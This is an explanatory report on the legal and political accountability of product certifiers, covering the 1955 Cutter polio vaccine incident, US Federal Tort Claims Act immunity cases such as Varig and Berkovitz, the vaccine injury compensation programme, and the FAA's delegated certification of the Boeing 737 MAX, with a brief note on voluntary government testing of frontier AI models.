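# Accountability of Certifying Agencies When Approved Products Cause Harm

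## How products are approved and how a certifier can be held to account

Many governments forbid companies to sell vaccines, drugs, aircraft, cars and the riskier medical devices until someone outside the company has agreed to the sale. A product's certifier is the public agency or private body whose agreement it needs, or in practice relies on. An approval regime is a system that keeps a product off the market until its certifier agrees.

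American drug approval grew out of a disaster involving a drug that no certifier had approved. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to the history in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI systems, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sold a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required clinical trials of effectiveness. Massengill alone had vouched for its drug. When an agency must approve a product before sale, the agency vouches for it too, and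 if the product then kills people, it is no longer obvious who should answer for the deaths.

### Who examines the product and who signs

Under direct agency approval, public officials both examine the application and sign the decision. They work mostly from documents. FDA experts review the results of laboratory, animal and human tests run by the manufacturer; the agency does not develop or test medical products itself. When it approves a drug, it has concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use. The evidence it requires varies with the product. As the FDA explains to consumers, the maker of a mechanical heart valve generally has to supply scientific evidence that the valve is safe and effective. The maker of a moderate-risk device, such as dialysis equipment, can usually take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance and show only that the device is substantially equivalent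 to one already on sale. Cosmetics and dietary supplements do not need approval.

Under delegated approval, the agency formally keeps the decision but private parties do part of the work. Aviation is the main example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for its manufacture and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. Harrison and Kolczynski (1978) describe this sequence in detail in *Government Liability for Certification of Aircraft*. The type certificate is a form of type approval, in which the agency approves one representative design and the approval covers every unit built to it. Congress allows the FAA to delegate testing, inspection and even the issuing of certificates. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* gives the example of an aircraft manufacturer with authority to approve design changes in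 its own products. The FAA says it delegates because it is short of resources, and that giving delegates the routine tasks lets its own staff concentrate on safety-critical and novel ones. It remains responsible for supervising the delegates, some of whom are employed by the companies whose work they check and sign off on the government's behalf.

Approval by a private body goes further, because an outside organisation examines the product and signs in its own name. European law uses this system for many products. An EU state designates a private organisation, known as a notified body, to check products against EU rules, and some especially safety-relevant goods must have its certificate, according to *The certification of particularly safety-relevant products by independent inspection bodies*, a guide from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The European Commission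 requires these bodies to be independent and impartial. It also lets manufacturers choose any designated body, and the manufacturer pays the fee.

Some private certifiers have no legal mandate and matter only because buyers insist on a certificate. Verbruggen (2022), in *Tort Liability of Private Safety Auditors in Global Value Chains*, describes Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower whose distributors and retailers would not trade with it unless it held a food safety certificate. PrimusLabs, a commercial auditor, supplied the certificate after a subcontractor audited the farm. Contaminated melons from the farm then made 147 people seriously ill and killed 33. Verbruggen also summarises research on audit failures, which found that auditors are laxer when the firm they inspect pays them, when they hope to sell it other services, and when rivals compete with them on price.

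In voluntary testing without a veto, a public body tests a product, but the maker can release it without the body's approval. The United States tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, this way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements with developers provide for "voluntary product improvements". A presidential order then asked companies for early access to new models but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Whether such a tester is a certifier is debatable, but it becomes one in practice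 if developers hold back models that do badly or if customers treat a completed test as evidence of safety.

### Why an approved product can still do harm

The most common reason is probably missing data. Even a drug trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare injury. Suppose a drug seriously injures one user in 10,000 and the company tests it on 3,000 people. There is about a 74 per cent chance that nobody in the trial suffers the injury. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will be injured, even if neither the company nor the certifier did anything wrong.

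A certifier that reviews the applicant's own results depends on the applicant's honesty. A company can commit fraud by withholding a bad result, or by submitting one version of a product for inspection and selling another.

A test may also be honest but too weak. Massengill's laboratory tested for flavour but never for toxicity. Verbruggen gives a later example of a factory inspection. The audit firm Bureau Veritas had twice inspected a garment supplier in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh before the building collapsed in 2013, but the standards it applied did not cover the building's structure. The 510(k) route compares a new device with an older one, which does not establish that the older device was safe.

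Products also change after approval. A manufacturer that makes a major change to a certified aircraft must apply to amend the certificate, so oversight depends heavily on who decides whether a change is major and how closely anyone reviews it. In the English case of *Perrett v Collins*, the builder of a kit aircraft fitted an unsuitable gearbox. The inspector knew of the change but still signed the permit to fly. On a test flight, the owner could not control the descent, and his passenger was injured.

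Finally, the certifier may have accepted the risk knowingly. The FDA tells the public that no product is totally free of risk, and it accepts more risk when the potential benefit is great, especially in treatments for life-threatening disease. The agency can therefore foresee deaths from such a drug and still be right to approve it.

### False approval and false refusal

A certifier makes a false approval when it approves a product that does more harm than good. An injury alone therefore does not prove a mistake. Approving a vaccine that injures a handful of people and saves thousands is not a false approval, even if the injuries are severe. A certifier makes a false refusal when it blocks or delays a product that would have done more good than harm. Both terms describe outcomes and do not imply fault. A reviewer may approve a harmful drug after careful work because the data showed no sign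 of the harm, or approve a good one by luck despite careless work.

Deaths are easier to trace to a certifier's decision when it lets a harmful product onto the market than when it delays a good one. Within a month of the elixir's release, doctors in Oklahoma were reporting deaths, and FDA inspectors went out to recover the remaining stock. Each death could be traced to a particular person who had taken the product. Suppose, by contrast, that a new heart drug would cut yearly deaths among 100,000 patients from 5,000 to 4,000. If the certifier holds it back for a year, 1,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. But no doctor can tell which of the 5,000 patients who died that year they were, so their families have no reason to connect the deaths to the certifier.

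The law adds to this contrast, because someone who sues over a product has to show that it caused the injury, and a patient who died waiting for a product never received it. There are exceptions. Patients with a fatal illness who know that a drug is under review can identify themselves as likely victims if it doesn't become available, and some of them campaign. And when an approved product slightly raises the rate of a common disease, as polluting cars do, nobody can tell which patients it harmed. In general, though, people blame certifiers far more readily for false approvals than for false refusals, which gives officials a reason to lean towards refusing.

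### Routes of accountability

How strongly officials lean depends on their exposure to blame, which is what a certifier stands to lose in money, office, reputation or liberty if a decision turns out badly. A certifier can incur such a loss in five ways.

- Damages: an injured person sues the certifier, and a court that finds for the claimant orders it to pay compensation.
- Criminal prosecution: a prosecutor charges the certifier or its officials with an offence, and a conviction brings a fine or prison.
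- Legislative or public inquiry: a parliamentary committee or an appointed panel gathers documents and testimony and publishes its view of who failed, but cannot itself punish anyone.
- Dismissal or budget cuts: ministers or legislators remove the people in charge or reduce the agency's money.
- Loss of the certifier's own licence: the authority that empowered a private certifier takes the power away.

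Certifiers cannot all be held to account in the same ways. A notified body holds a designation, typically for five years, which the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw if monitoring finds failings, according to *Notified Bodies*, a guide for manufacturers. No one licenses the FDA, so it cannot be sanctioned this way. Public agencies are more exposed to politicians, who can apply pressure without dismissing anyone. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US testing centre for AI, which had by then been renamed, had been told to report informally to a White House office. An agency in that position may worry more about the White House's verdict than the public's.

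Insurance and contracts weaken the threat of damages because someone else may bear the loss when a certifier is found liable. EU rules require a notified body to have adequate insurance unless national law covers its liability, so an insurer may pay much of any award. In the food and factory audits that Verbruggen studied, the contract usually requires the inspected firm to reimburse the auditor if third parties sue over that firm's breaches of safety rules.

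### Negligence and duty of care

Most claims for damages against a certifier allege negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone else a loss. *In Compliance Magazine* explains that reasonable care by manufacturers is usually judged by weighing the probability and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. If a $1,000 test would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 million injury, it would prevent an expected loss of $10,000, so a company that skips the test has been careless.

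The claimant must show both that the defendant was careless and that it owed a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take care towards that particular person or class of people. Without this duty, a certifier that inspected carelessly is not liable to the victim. To decide whether a duty exists, English courts ask whether the defendant could foresee the harm, whether the relationship between the defendant and the claimant was close enough (proximity), and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

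Two English decisions reached opposite conclusions on whether a certifier owes a duty of care to those harmed. In *Perrett v Collins*, the court held that the aircraft inspector owed a duty to the injured passenger, because the aircraft could not lawfully fly without the inspector's approval and a passenger is entitled to assume that an inspector has taken proper care. In the *Nicholas H*, a ship surveyor allowed a vessel with cracks in its hull to finish its voyage after temporary repairs. It sank, and the cargo owners sued the surveyor's organisation. The House of Lords found no duty, because the shipowner was primarily responsible for the vessel and the surveyor's role was subsidiary. The judges also gave weight to the contracts and insurance that already divided losses at sea. Later courts have declined to extend this reasoning, which concerned lost goods, to personal injury.

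A certifier's contract matters as much as its conduct. Canadian courts dismissed a claim against Bureau Veritas over the Rana Plaza collapse, chiefly because the time limit for suing had passed, but also because the firm had never agreed to inspect the building's structure. The firm accepted that it would have owed the workers a duty for anything within the scope of its audit. Verbruggen concludes that private auditors' liability depends mainly on what they agree to do. A private certifier can therefore reduce its legal risk by agreeing to inspect less.

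Public certifiers have argued that they owe no duty to individuals. Harrison and Kolczynski maintained that the FAA certifies aircraft for the benefit of the public as a whole. They contrasted this with air traffic control, a service to particular flights that the government must perform with due care. Both were lawyers in the FAA's litigation division and were arguing the agency's side, but they acknowledged that several district courts had implied the opposite. In the United States, immunity rules also protect the government from many suits even where a private certifier would be liable.

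### The manufacturer's share

The manufacturer remains responsible for the product, which it designed, profits from and knows best. In *Nicholas H* terms, its responsibility is primary and the certifier's is secondary. Since the 1960s American courts have applied strict liability to defective products, so a person suing the manufacturer must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A claim against the certifier still generally requires proof of negligence. Injured people therefore have good reason to sue the manufacturer first, and the certifier when the manufacturer is bankrupt or the law shields it.

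The manufacturer and the certifier each still have responsibilities after approval. Holders of FAA certificates must report serious failures and defects to the agency, which can then order corrections, limit flights or ground the aircraft. A manufacturer that hides a defect has failed in its duty to report. If the certifier receives a report and does nothing, it has made a new decision, and it may be more accountable for that decision than for the original approval.

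Vaccines, aircraft and cars are very different products, so this report compares what happened to their certifiers by asking the same four questions about each case. Who approved the product, including both those who examined it and those who signed? Who was held to account for the approval, and through what process? Who paid: the manufacturer, the certifier, an insurer, the taxpayer or the injured themselves? What changed afterwards, and in particular, did the certifier become stricter or laxer? The report treats accountability and payment separately because one often happens without the other. For example, a treasury can compensate every victim while everyone who signed the approval keeps their job.

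## Polio vaccine licences and the immunity of the US government

In April 1955 the US government licensed six companies to make the first polio vaccine. Within two weeks doctors were reporting paralysis in children given vaccine from one of them, Cutter Laboratories of California. Several senior officials left their posts and Cutter paid damages, but it remained unclear for decades whether injured people could also recover damages from the government for a bad licence. The Supreme Court settled much of that question in 1988, in a case about a later polio vaccine.

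### The Cutter vaccine

Jonas Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had treated with formaldehyde so that it could no longer cause disease but would still prompt the body to make antibodies. Nearly two million children took part in a field trial in 1954. Each batch, or lot, of trial vaccine had to pass safety tests at the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's own laboratory, and the Laboratory of Biologics Control, the part of the Public Health Service that regulated vaccines.

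The trial's organisers announced its success on 12 April 1955. A panel of consultants met that day and unanimously backed licensing. Oveta Culp Hobby, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, signed the licences at 5.15 pm, as The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025) recounts. The control laboratory released 13 lots within two days, four of them Cutter's. It could do so because the companies had been sending it records and samples since January.

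The triple testing ended with the trial. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the laboratory released most of the commercial lots after reviewing the manufacturers' written records. It completed its own tissue-culture tests for live virus on about half of them, and monkey tests on only six.

The written records had a serious gap, because companies submitted them only for lots they wanted to sell and did not have to mention lots they had thrown away. Suppose a company makes 20 lots, eight of which contain live virus, and its test catches six of the eight. It discards those six and submits records for the other 14, all showing no live virus, though two of the lots are contaminated. An examiner who sees only those 14 records has no reason to suspect that the process is failing, which would be clear from all 20 results. Cutter had in fact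 discarded or reworked many lots without telling the government.

Several faults combined to leave live virus in the vaccine. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of the physician Paul Offit's history of the episode, Treanor (2006) lists a killing process that the manufacturers did not fully understand, an extremely virulent starting strain, insensitive tests and a seemingly trivial switch to glass filters. The government had some warning. In early 1954, two of the first six experimental lots failed the government's safety tests, and two more failed the manufacturers' own. Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the control laboratory, also reported that vaccine had paralysed some of her monkeys, but her superiors rejected her report.

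The Public Health Service learned of a paralysed child in Chicago on 25 April and of five more cases from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company alerted its distributors within an hour. By late May investigators had counted 69 cases among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, or 17 per 100,000, while the rate for the other manufacturers' vaccines was below 1 per 100,000. In 43 of 55 paralytic cases with complete records, paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection.

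The Public Health Service had counted only the early cases. According to Time, its final investigation found polio in 79 vaccinated children and 90 of their contacts, and traced the excess cases to six of Cutter's 17 lots. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives a later estimate of at least 220,000 people exposed to the virus, including 100,000 household contacts of vaccinated children. Most had a mild illness, but 164 were severely paralysed and 10 died.

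The government became much stricter. On 7 May Scheele recommended halting all polio vaccination while inspectors visited each manufacturer. When vaccination resumed, companies had to test more of the vaccine at two critical stages, one of them after bottling. Production requirements that had served only as guides became binding regulations. The control laboratory became a separate Division of Biologics Standards, which had more staff and stationed scientists in the factories.

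This caution slowed the supply of vaccine. The laboratory had cleared about 10.5 million cubic centimetres (roughly one per injection) in the two weeks after licensing, but it cleared only about 1.8 million in the six weeks after the new rules took effect. Some children probably caught polio that summer because they were still waiting to be vaccinated.

Officials faced political consequences for the approval. At a congressional hearing in June, the control laboratory was blamed for scrutinising the vaccine too little. A senator called for Hobby's dismissal for "gross incompetency". She resigned on 13 July, citing her husband's health, so it is unclear how much the vaccine contributed. William Sebrell, director of the National Institutes of Health, left at the end of the month. The head of the institute that housed the control laboratory lost his job.

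Cutter paid the families who sued it. In the first trial, *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories*, the jury decided that the company had not been negligent, because it had followed the available guidelines and released only lots that passed the recommended tests. But the jury held Cutter liable for breaking an implied warranty, an unwritten promise that the vaccine would be safe when used as directed. A government licence and passing test results therefore did not protect the manufacturer from liability. Whether the licensing agency could also be liable depended on a statute that was then nine years old.

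### The Federal Tort Claims Act

For most of American history, nobody could sue the federal government for injuries caused by its carelessness. Under sovereign immunity, the rule that a government cannot be sued without its consent, victims had to ask Congress for a private bill awarding them money. Congress gave general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States for injuries that federal employees negligently cause while doing their jobs, if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the negligence occurred. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

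Congress attached a list of exceptions. The most important for certifiers is the discretionary function exception, which keeps the government immune for decisions involving policy judgment. It covers any claim based on a federal employee's performance of "a discretionary function or duty", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The government can therefore remain immune even when an official's careless choice injures someone.

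Congress had regulators in mind when it wrote these words. Chief Justice Burger (1984), in an opinion on aircraft certification, traced them to earlier bills that had exempted the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission by name. In 1942 the drafters replaced the names with general language. An assistant attorney general told Congress that a suit for damages was the wrong way to test whether a regulator had used its discretion properly, but that people could still sue over ordinary wrongs by a regulator's employees.

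In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court read the discretionary function exception broadly. After the Second World War the government had organised the production of ammonium nitrate fertiliser for export to occupied countries. In 1947 a cargo of it exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The claimants blamed the cabinet's decision to export the fertiliser, the failure to test whether it could explode, the manufacturing plan, and poor supervision of storage and loading. The Court held the government immune for all of these. The majority wrote that "where there is room for policy judgment and decision there is discretion", and that subordinates who carried out the plan shared the protection. In 1955 Congress voted to compensate the victims.

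Two years after *Dalehite*, the Court found a limit to immunity in *Indian Towing*, a case about a Coast Guard lighthouse whose light had failed. Operating a lighthouse was a policy choice, but once the Coast Guard had chosen to do so and sailors relied on the light, it had to maintain the light with reasonable care. Licensing a vaccine could resemble the fertiliser programme, if it was a judgment about how much risk to run for a public purpose, or maintaining the lighthouse, if it was a routine step in carrying out a decision already made.

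A federal appeals court in Philadelphia favoured the second comparison in *Griffin v. United States* (1974). Mrs Griffin had become paralysed after taking Albert Sabin's type of oral polio vaccine, which contains live but weakened virus. Before releasing a lot, the Division of Biologics Standards was required by regulation to compare the damage it did to monkeys' nervous systems with the damage from a reference vaccine. The Division's officials had released the lot after allowing for biological variation, which the regulation did not mention. The judges accepted that comparing the vaccines took judgment, but held that this was scientific judgment about a measurement and did not involve weighing public interests. The exception therefore did not apply, and the government was liable.

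### Aircraft that nobody had inspected

Ten years later the Supreme Court gave certifiers much more protection in *United States v. Varig Airlines*, the aircraft case in which Burger wrote the opinion. It combined claims from two fires. In 1973 a Boeing 707 of the Brazilian airline Varig caught fire near Paris, and smoke from a rear lavatory killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The claimants argued that the government should not have certified the design in 1958, because the lavatory's towel bin could not contain a fire, which safety regulations required it to do. The other fire, in 1968, broke out on a small De Havilland Dove in flight near Las Vegas, killing four. A contractor had installed a petrol-burning cabin heater whose fuel line was defective, and the FAA had approved the installation.

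There was no sign that any government inspector had looked at the towel bin or the heater. The FAA relied on spot checks, in which the manufacturer carried out all the tests and inspections and the agency examined a sample. Under the agency's manuals, inspectors were to check more of the work of an inexperienced manufacturer and less of the work of one with a good record. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers. One manufacturer estimated that its application for a new wide-body aircraft would include about 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports.

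The Court ruled unanimously for the government. Burger wrote that the FAA's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it". He held that the decision to use spot checks was a policy choice, because it balanced safety against the agency's limited staff and money. The choices of individual inspectors were also immune, since under the manuals they had to judge how far to trust each manufacturer. The regulation on fire-resistant bins did not help the claimants, because it applied to the manufacturer and no rule obliged the FAA to check that particular bin.

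### What Berkovitz made open to suit

The government then argued that *Varig* protected everything regulators did. The case that tested this argument began in May 1979, when two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz took a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine made by Lederle Laboratories. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family settled with Lederle and sued the United States over its decisions to license Orimune in 1963 and to release the lot his dose came from. The appeals court that had decided *Griffin* threw out the claim because it now thought vaccine approval was wholly discretionary.

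The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. In *Berkovitz v. United States*, Justice Marshall (1988) wrote that the exception protects discretionary functions, not all regulatory functions, and set out a two-step test.

1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or agency policy told the official exactly what to do, there was no discretion to protect, and the claim can go ahead.
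2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that involves public policy, meaning social, economic or political considerations? If so, the government is immune. If not, the claim can go ahead.

The Berkovitz family alleged that the agency had licensed Orimune without the required data, licensed it even though it did not meet the safety standards, and knowingly released an unsafe lot. The claim about the safety standards was unclear, so Marshall considered three versions of it. The family had not challenged the agency's general policy on checking lots, but he also explained how the test would apply to such a challenge.

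| Claim | Official's freedom to choose | Could the claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency licensed Orimune without receiving the required test data | None: it had to have the data first | Yes |
| It licensed Orimune without deciding whether the vaccine met the standards | None: it had to examine the product and decide | Yes |
| It found that Orimune failed the standards and licensed it anyway | None: it could license only a product that complied | Yes |
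| It decided that Orimune met the standards, but was wrong | Unclear: applying the standards might or might not involve policy | The trial court had to find out |
| It adopted a poor policy for checking individual lots (not alleged by the family) | Wide: the regulations left the method to the agency | No |
| It released a lot that it knew to be unsafe, against its own policy | None, if the policy was as the family described | Yes |

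An agency can create a duty for itself through its own policy. The regulations allowed but did not require the agency to test individual vaccine lots. It could have chosen spot checks, as the FAA had, and nobody could have sued over that choice. But the family claimed that the agency had adopted a policy of testing every lot and blocking any that failed. If so, its staff were not free to release a failed lot, just as if Congress had forbidden it.

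The hardest claim to classify was that the agency had simply made a mistake. One of the disputed standards, on neurovirulence (the virus's capacity to damage the nervous system), required a comparison in monkeys between the vaccine and a reference product, as in *Griffin*. The family argued that this comparison was objective science, while the government argued that it involved policy judgment. Marshall thought the regulations were too obscure to settle the point on the existing record, and sent it back to the lower courts.

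Federal judges in Maryland heard a group of claims over Orimune together, as the Sabin oral polio vaccine litigation. The trial court held that the agency had broken its own neurovirulence rules in approving the vaccine, and that those rules left no room for policy judgment. An appeals court upheld the government's liability in 1993. The United States had to pay people paralysed by a licensed vaccine because the agency had departed from a binding procedure, not because Orimune was a bad product on balance. A live polio vaccine will paralyse a few people even if officials follow every rule, and those people had no claim under the Act.

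The Supreme Court restored some of the government's protection in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), which concerned the supervision of a failing savings bank in Texas. Thomas Gaubert, its largest shareholder, claimed that federal regulators had involved themselves in the bank's daily business and ruined it. The appeals court had allowed part of his claim, reasoning that only high-level planning was immune. The Supreme Court rejected this distinction because officials who manage day-to-day operations can make policy choices too. It also made the second step of the *Berkovitz* test easier for the government to pass. If a rule gives an official discretion, courts presume that the official used it for reasons of policy. The government does not have to show that anyone thought about policy, only that the decision was "susceptible to policy analysis".

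If a certifier's manual lets an inspector decide which tests to run, and he skips one because he wants to leave early, the government still has a strong argument for immunity. His real reason had nothing to do with policy, but the decision itself is open to policy analysis. The *Gaubert* majority did give an example of discretion that falls outside the exception. An official who drives carelessly on government business is not protected, because the choices he makes while driving are not policy choices.

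### Relying on a certificate

The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation, which is a further obstacle for people who lose money because they trusted a certificate. The Supreme Court has applied this exclusion to negligent as well as deliberate misstatements. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), it rejected a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house because a government appraiser had negligently overvalued it. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), however, it allowed a homeowner to sue over an agency's negligent supervision of the building work, because her claim did not depend on anything the agency had told her.

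A claim over a certificate can be treated as one of misrepresentation or of careless inspection. In *Varig* the government argued that the claimants were really complaining of a false statement in the certificate. The appeals court disagreed, saying that their complaint was about a careless inspection, and the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the point. The owner of the Dove had bought it partly because the FAA had approved the heater, which makes his claim look like one of misrepresentation. A passenger who has never seen the certificate has a stronger answer to the misrepresentation defence.

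*GATX/Airlog v. United States* (2002) shows how little recourse a business has if the FAA changes its mind about a design it approved. The agency had approved a design for converting Boeing 747 passenger aircraft into freighters. In 1996 it decided that the converted aircraft were not strong enough and reduced the weight they could carry so much that they were no longer worth flying. GATX/Airlog, which was responsible for the conversions, sued the FAA for approving them negligently. It argued that the agency had no discretion to approve a design that broke the rules, much as the Berkovitz family had argued about Orimune. The appeals court instead applied *Varig* and held that deciding whether a design complied, and how closely to review it, required policy judgment.

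The vaccine and aircraft cases differ only slightly. Both agencies could approve only products that met their standards, but the vaccine regulations prescribed how officials had to determine this, while the FAA's manuals let engineers decide how much to check. The FAA later relied on the same immunity against claims over the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court returned to the Federal Tort Claims Act in *Martin v. United States* (2025), after FBI agents looking for a gang member broke into the wrong house in Atlanta. A separate clause of the Act lets people sue over assaults, false arrests and certain other deliberate wrongs by federal law enforcement officers. The appeals court had treated this clause as overriding the discretionary function exception. According to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States*, the justices unanimously held that it overrides only the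 Act's exception for deliberate wrongs.

The family had also asked the Court to decide when the discretionary function exception blocks claims over such raids. Justice Neil Gorsuch acknowledged that lower courts disagreed, as SCOTUSblog reported, but declined to answer. On 7 October 2026 the appeals court ruled that the government was immune from the family's claim. Like the Supreme Court's ruling, this left the two-step test in place. The three judges said that their court's earlier decisions bound them, and they urged the full court to reconsider those decisions, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial for a* (2026).

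If the law changes, it may start with policing. *Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception* (Harvey, 2026) proposes, for law enforcement only, that the government should have to prove that the exception applies, and that the exception should not cover officials who carry out operations without authority to make policy. If courts extended this proposal to certifiers, they would have to reconsider the part of *Varig* that protects individual inspectors, though the decision to use spot checks would remain immune.

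### Whether certifiers should be immune

The main argument for immunity is that judges are badly placed to review how an agency spends its time. A court that hears about a fire in a towel bin sees the one item an engineer did not check, without seeing the thousands that engineers checked instead or what they would have had to neglect to reach the bin. Burger wrote that such suits invite judges to "second-guess" political, social and economic judgments that Congress had given to the agency.

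Liability would also give certifiers even more reason to refuse approval, since in practice people can sue only over mistaken approvals. More refusals might do harm too. In the summer of 1955, every week without vaccine left children unprotected during the polio season. And if the Treasury had to pay whenever an inspector missed a defect, taxpayers would in effect insure manufacturers against their own mistakes.

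However, the exception seems to reward vague rules. Suppose one vaccine agency requires its staff to test every lot, and another lets them test any lot they think fit. The first probably protects the public better, but it is the only one of the two that a family can sue if staff skip a test and a child is paralysed. An agency's lawyers therefore have a reason to write "may" instead of "must". The history of polio vaccine fits this worry. After Cutter, the government replaced guidance with binding regulations, and its breach of such regulations later made it liable for Orimune. The FAA, which kept its discretion, won its case even though nobody had looked at the parts that caught fire.

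This may not influence agencies much, because they rarely pay the damages themselves. The Treasury pays most awards from a standing fund for judgments against the United States, not from the agency's budget. Officials are not personally liable for ordinary negligence in their work. Agencies also have other reasons to write firm rules. Manufacturers want to know what they must submit, and Congress can impose a duty without the agency's agreement.

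The distinction also has some logic. Marshall cited an earlier ruling that the threat of a suit does not distort conduct in which an official has no choice to make. A reviewer who must collect the test data before issuing a licence can avoid liability by collecting it, without becoming more reluctant to approve good vaccines. Liability for weighing risks and benefits wrongly could make the same reviewer too cautious. But the rule leaves no remedy when officials use real discretion carelessly, and much of a certifier's most important work involves such discretion.

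### The vaccine compensation fund

Manufacturers had no such immunity. Offit argues that the Cutter verdict, which made a company pay damages even though it had not been negligent, set a precedent that almost destroyed the American vaccine industry, and Treanor finds the argument convincing. When insurers would not cover a swine flu vaccine in 1976, Congress made the United States the defendant in place of the companies. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines were driving up prices and pushing manufacturers out of the market.

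Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault compensation programme. A person injured by a covered vaccine, including polio vaccine, must apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer. A special master at the US Court of Federal Claims decides the claim, and the government's health secretary is the opposing party. The claimant does not have to show negligence or a defect in the vaccine. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each must appear. If an injury fits the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. If it does not fit, the claimant must prove that the vaccine caused it.

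The programme covers medical care and lost earnings, and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. It is funded by a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents per disease prevented, so vaccine buyers pay for the injuries. Dissatisfied claimants can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, although preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, now blocks many of those suits. By 2025 the programme had awarded more than $5 billion.

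Someone in Kevan Berkovitz's position would now have a much easier route to compensation. A special master needs to decide only whether the vaccine caused the injury, and can award millions of dollars. The claimant would not need to discover which tests the agency had skipped, or argue about whether an official had used policy judgment. But Berkovitz's lawsuit forced the government to explain in court how it approved the vaccine, whereas a special master can make an award without asking whether the agency should have licensed it.

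## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, but Boeing employees had carried out most of the checks on the agency's behalf. Boeing has since paid billions of dollars and faced a criminal charge. The FAA went through several official inquiries, and Congress restricted how it may delegate certification work.

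### How the FAA delegates

By statute, the FAA may delegate certification work only to a "qualified private person". For decades the agency relied heavily on individuals called designated engineering representatives. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but an FAA contact supervised each of them.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company and the company appoints people to act for the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing chose, paid and supervised them. They dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers, partly because the agency wanted fewer queries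 from individual representatives. One engineer who had served under both ODA and the earlier system told The Seattle Times that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check had gone.

In 2013 the FAA delegated about a third of the MAX's certification tasks (28 of 87) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 87 per cent (79 of 91). The House committee took these figures from a timeline that the Department of Transportation's inspector general published in June 2020.

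Which tasks the FAA delegated matters more than how many, because some involved routine documents and others critical safety assessments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the delegation. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, but later delegated those too.

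### How MCAS passed certification

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the agency's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design has to show compliance only for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The MAX therefore needed only an amended type certificate, and some parts of it had to meet only older standards than a new design would. The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing had argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

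The new engines sat further forward and higher than the old ones, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to compensate. Sensors on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

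MCAS originally worked only in hard turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a stronger version that worked at low speed, did not require a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS could move the stabiliser again.

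The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with the single-sensor design.

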